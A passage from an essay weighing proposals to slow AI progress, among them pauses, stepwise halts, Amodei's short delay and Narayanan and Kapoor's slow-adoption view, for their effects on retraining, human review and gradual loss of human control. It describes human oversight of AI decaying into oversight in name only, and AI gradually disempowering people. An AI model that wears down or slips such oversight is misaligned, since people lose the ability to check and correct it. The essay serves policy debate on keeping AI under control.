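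The proposed slower pace would give people time to retrain and legislators time to guarantee a living wage. During a three-year degree, AI would improve only about a third to two-thirds as much as it did in 2025, so a student could be reasonably confident that the job she was training for would still exist. If so, the slower pace could prevent some of the harm that Kulveit and colleagues expect when people stop learning skills that AI may soon have.

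The slowdown would also give organisations much longer to depend on the systems they already had. Three improvements as large as 2025's would take 15 to 30 years. If the benefits agency stopped teaching unaided casework at the start and had the same turnover as before, only 21% of its staff could still do it after 15 years. The proposal slows gains in capability, so people would need separate rules to keep teaching, testing and human authority in place.

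One commenter thinks a complete pause would serve the same purposes and be easier to enforce, and that researchers could start again if they found they needed more advanced systems. The proposal's author had asked how anyone would know when it was safe to end a pause. The commenter replies that nobody would know whether it was safe to keep going either, because steady progress would show only that people were still alive or that it was too late.

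Another commenter wants AI to advance in steps. Development would stop until there was broad agreement that scientists understood the most powerful existing systems, and ideally that societies knew how to respond to the changes those systems would bring. Then it would advance and stop again. The commenter was responding to a proposal whose author had compared today's safety research to making jet airliners safe when only propeller planes exist. The commenter answers that engineers haven't yet made the propeller planes safe. They know many tricks for keeping them in the air but lack a science of flight.

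Halts would also make oversight easier. An agency that used the same AI system for six years could learn which claims it got wrong, train reviewers to find those mistakes and check whether the reviewers caught them. If the system changed every few months, the results of each test would soon be out of date. But the agency might also dismiss its reviewers during those six years. Companies waiting to sell the next system would be satisfied sooner than most, so much would depend on who had to agree that people understood the current one well enough to end the halt.

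### When slowness is only expected

All of these plans assume that someone has to slow AI down. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists known for their work on the limits of AI, disagree in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to take decades to transform the economy even without a treaty, because companies have to turn new methods into useful products, people have to learn to use them, and organisations have to rearrange their work around them. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electric motors because their owners had to redesign buildings laid out for steam power.

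Narayanan and Kapoor think people will still have work, because more and more jobs will consist of instructing, monitoring and correcting AI. They also expect competition to encourage careful control, since badly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be profitable. Self-driving cars seem to support this. Uber and Cruise gave up their robotaxi projects after serious accidents, while the more careful Waymo expanded. But people can see when a car hits a pedestrian, and investigators can tell whose car it was. A sick person who wrongly loses her benefits may never find out that AI made a mistake, so the benefits agency has less to fear from careless oversight.

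Narayanan and Kapoor predict jobs supervising AI, but that supervision could quickly come to exist in name only. Human review declined within about two years at the software company that doubled its output. Even if the economy changes slowly on average, particular jobs can change very fast.

American adoption figures fit the prediction of slow change better. If the share of firms that use AI kept rising at its recent pace of about six percentage points a year, every firm would be using it by about 2039. Under Plan A, AI would have eliminated most jobs by then, so the plan's slow transition would be much faster than the one Narayanan and Kapoor expect if nobody intervenes. Alexander accepts that he would be wrong about everything if AI were only going to bring a few useful inventions in the 2040s. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten points out that ordinary competition could gradually disempower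 people even without superintelligence. Another wishes Plan A included more on what to do if AI's ability to improve itself stalls.

If the transition to AI is expected to be slow, that slowness protects people to the extent that their own decisions cause it. If a hospital delays an AI system because its doctors want better evidence, its insurer asks questions and a patient group objects, people are still exercising control. The same delay would show much less human control if the hospital were only waiting for cheaper software. People could also lose this protection gradually. Once AI systems produce the evidence, assess the insurance and respond to the patients, the next system may arrive much faster than a forecast based on earlier delays would suggest.

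A forecast of slow change can also encourage governments to wait. Narayanan and Kapoor don't recommend waiting and want governments to make institutions more resilient. But a minister told she has thirty years may leave that work to her successors, just as Davidson would leave most work on gradual loss of control until the problem appears. The slow transition would then happen without anyone having chosen it or set conditions on it.

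### What a short delay could achieve

Dario Amodei made a much more modest request in September 2026, after the summer's incidents with AI agents. He called for "an extra year or two", and wanted outside evaluators to work inside AI companies and the industry to coordinate its pace. Two years would add little drift, since 81% of the benefits agency's staff who could work without AI would still be there. But California needed 2 years and 7 months to introduce a narrow rule on firing people, so a two-year delay would help most if legislators had already drafted the laws they wanted to pass.

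| Proposal | What it slows | Are people still needed? | What people check | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | Capability | Mostly not by 2037 | Chips, training and research | Confidence that AI is aligned |
| Treaty against premature superintelligence | Capability | Yes, where today's AI falls short | Chips, training and research | Development no longer risks catastrophe |
| Destroying chip factories | Capability, then adoption as chips fail | Yes, increasingly | Factories and hidden chips | No set end |
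| Aguirre's limits | Autonomous, general and highly intelligent AI | Yes, to direct AI tools | Computing power | No set end |
| A year's progress in five or ten | Capability | Less with each improvement | Whether chips train or run AI | Superintelligence |
| Halting in steps | Capability | Less with each step | Understanding of current AI | Each halt ends with broad agreement |
| *AI as Normal Technology* | Nothing deliberately | Yes, to control AI | Harm from AI in use | Nothing to end |
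| Amodei's delay | Capability | About as much as before | AI companies, from the inside | A year or two passes |

Nearly all the conditions in the last column concern AI, but supporters of Plan A could add one about people. The United States and China might agree to raise the capability ceiling only after each had run its courts, police and benefit payments for a week with human staff alone. A country where 8% of people had jobs could pass this test if it had kept enough of them in those services. Its government would have to decide to keep those jobs by about 2033, before most other jobs had gone.
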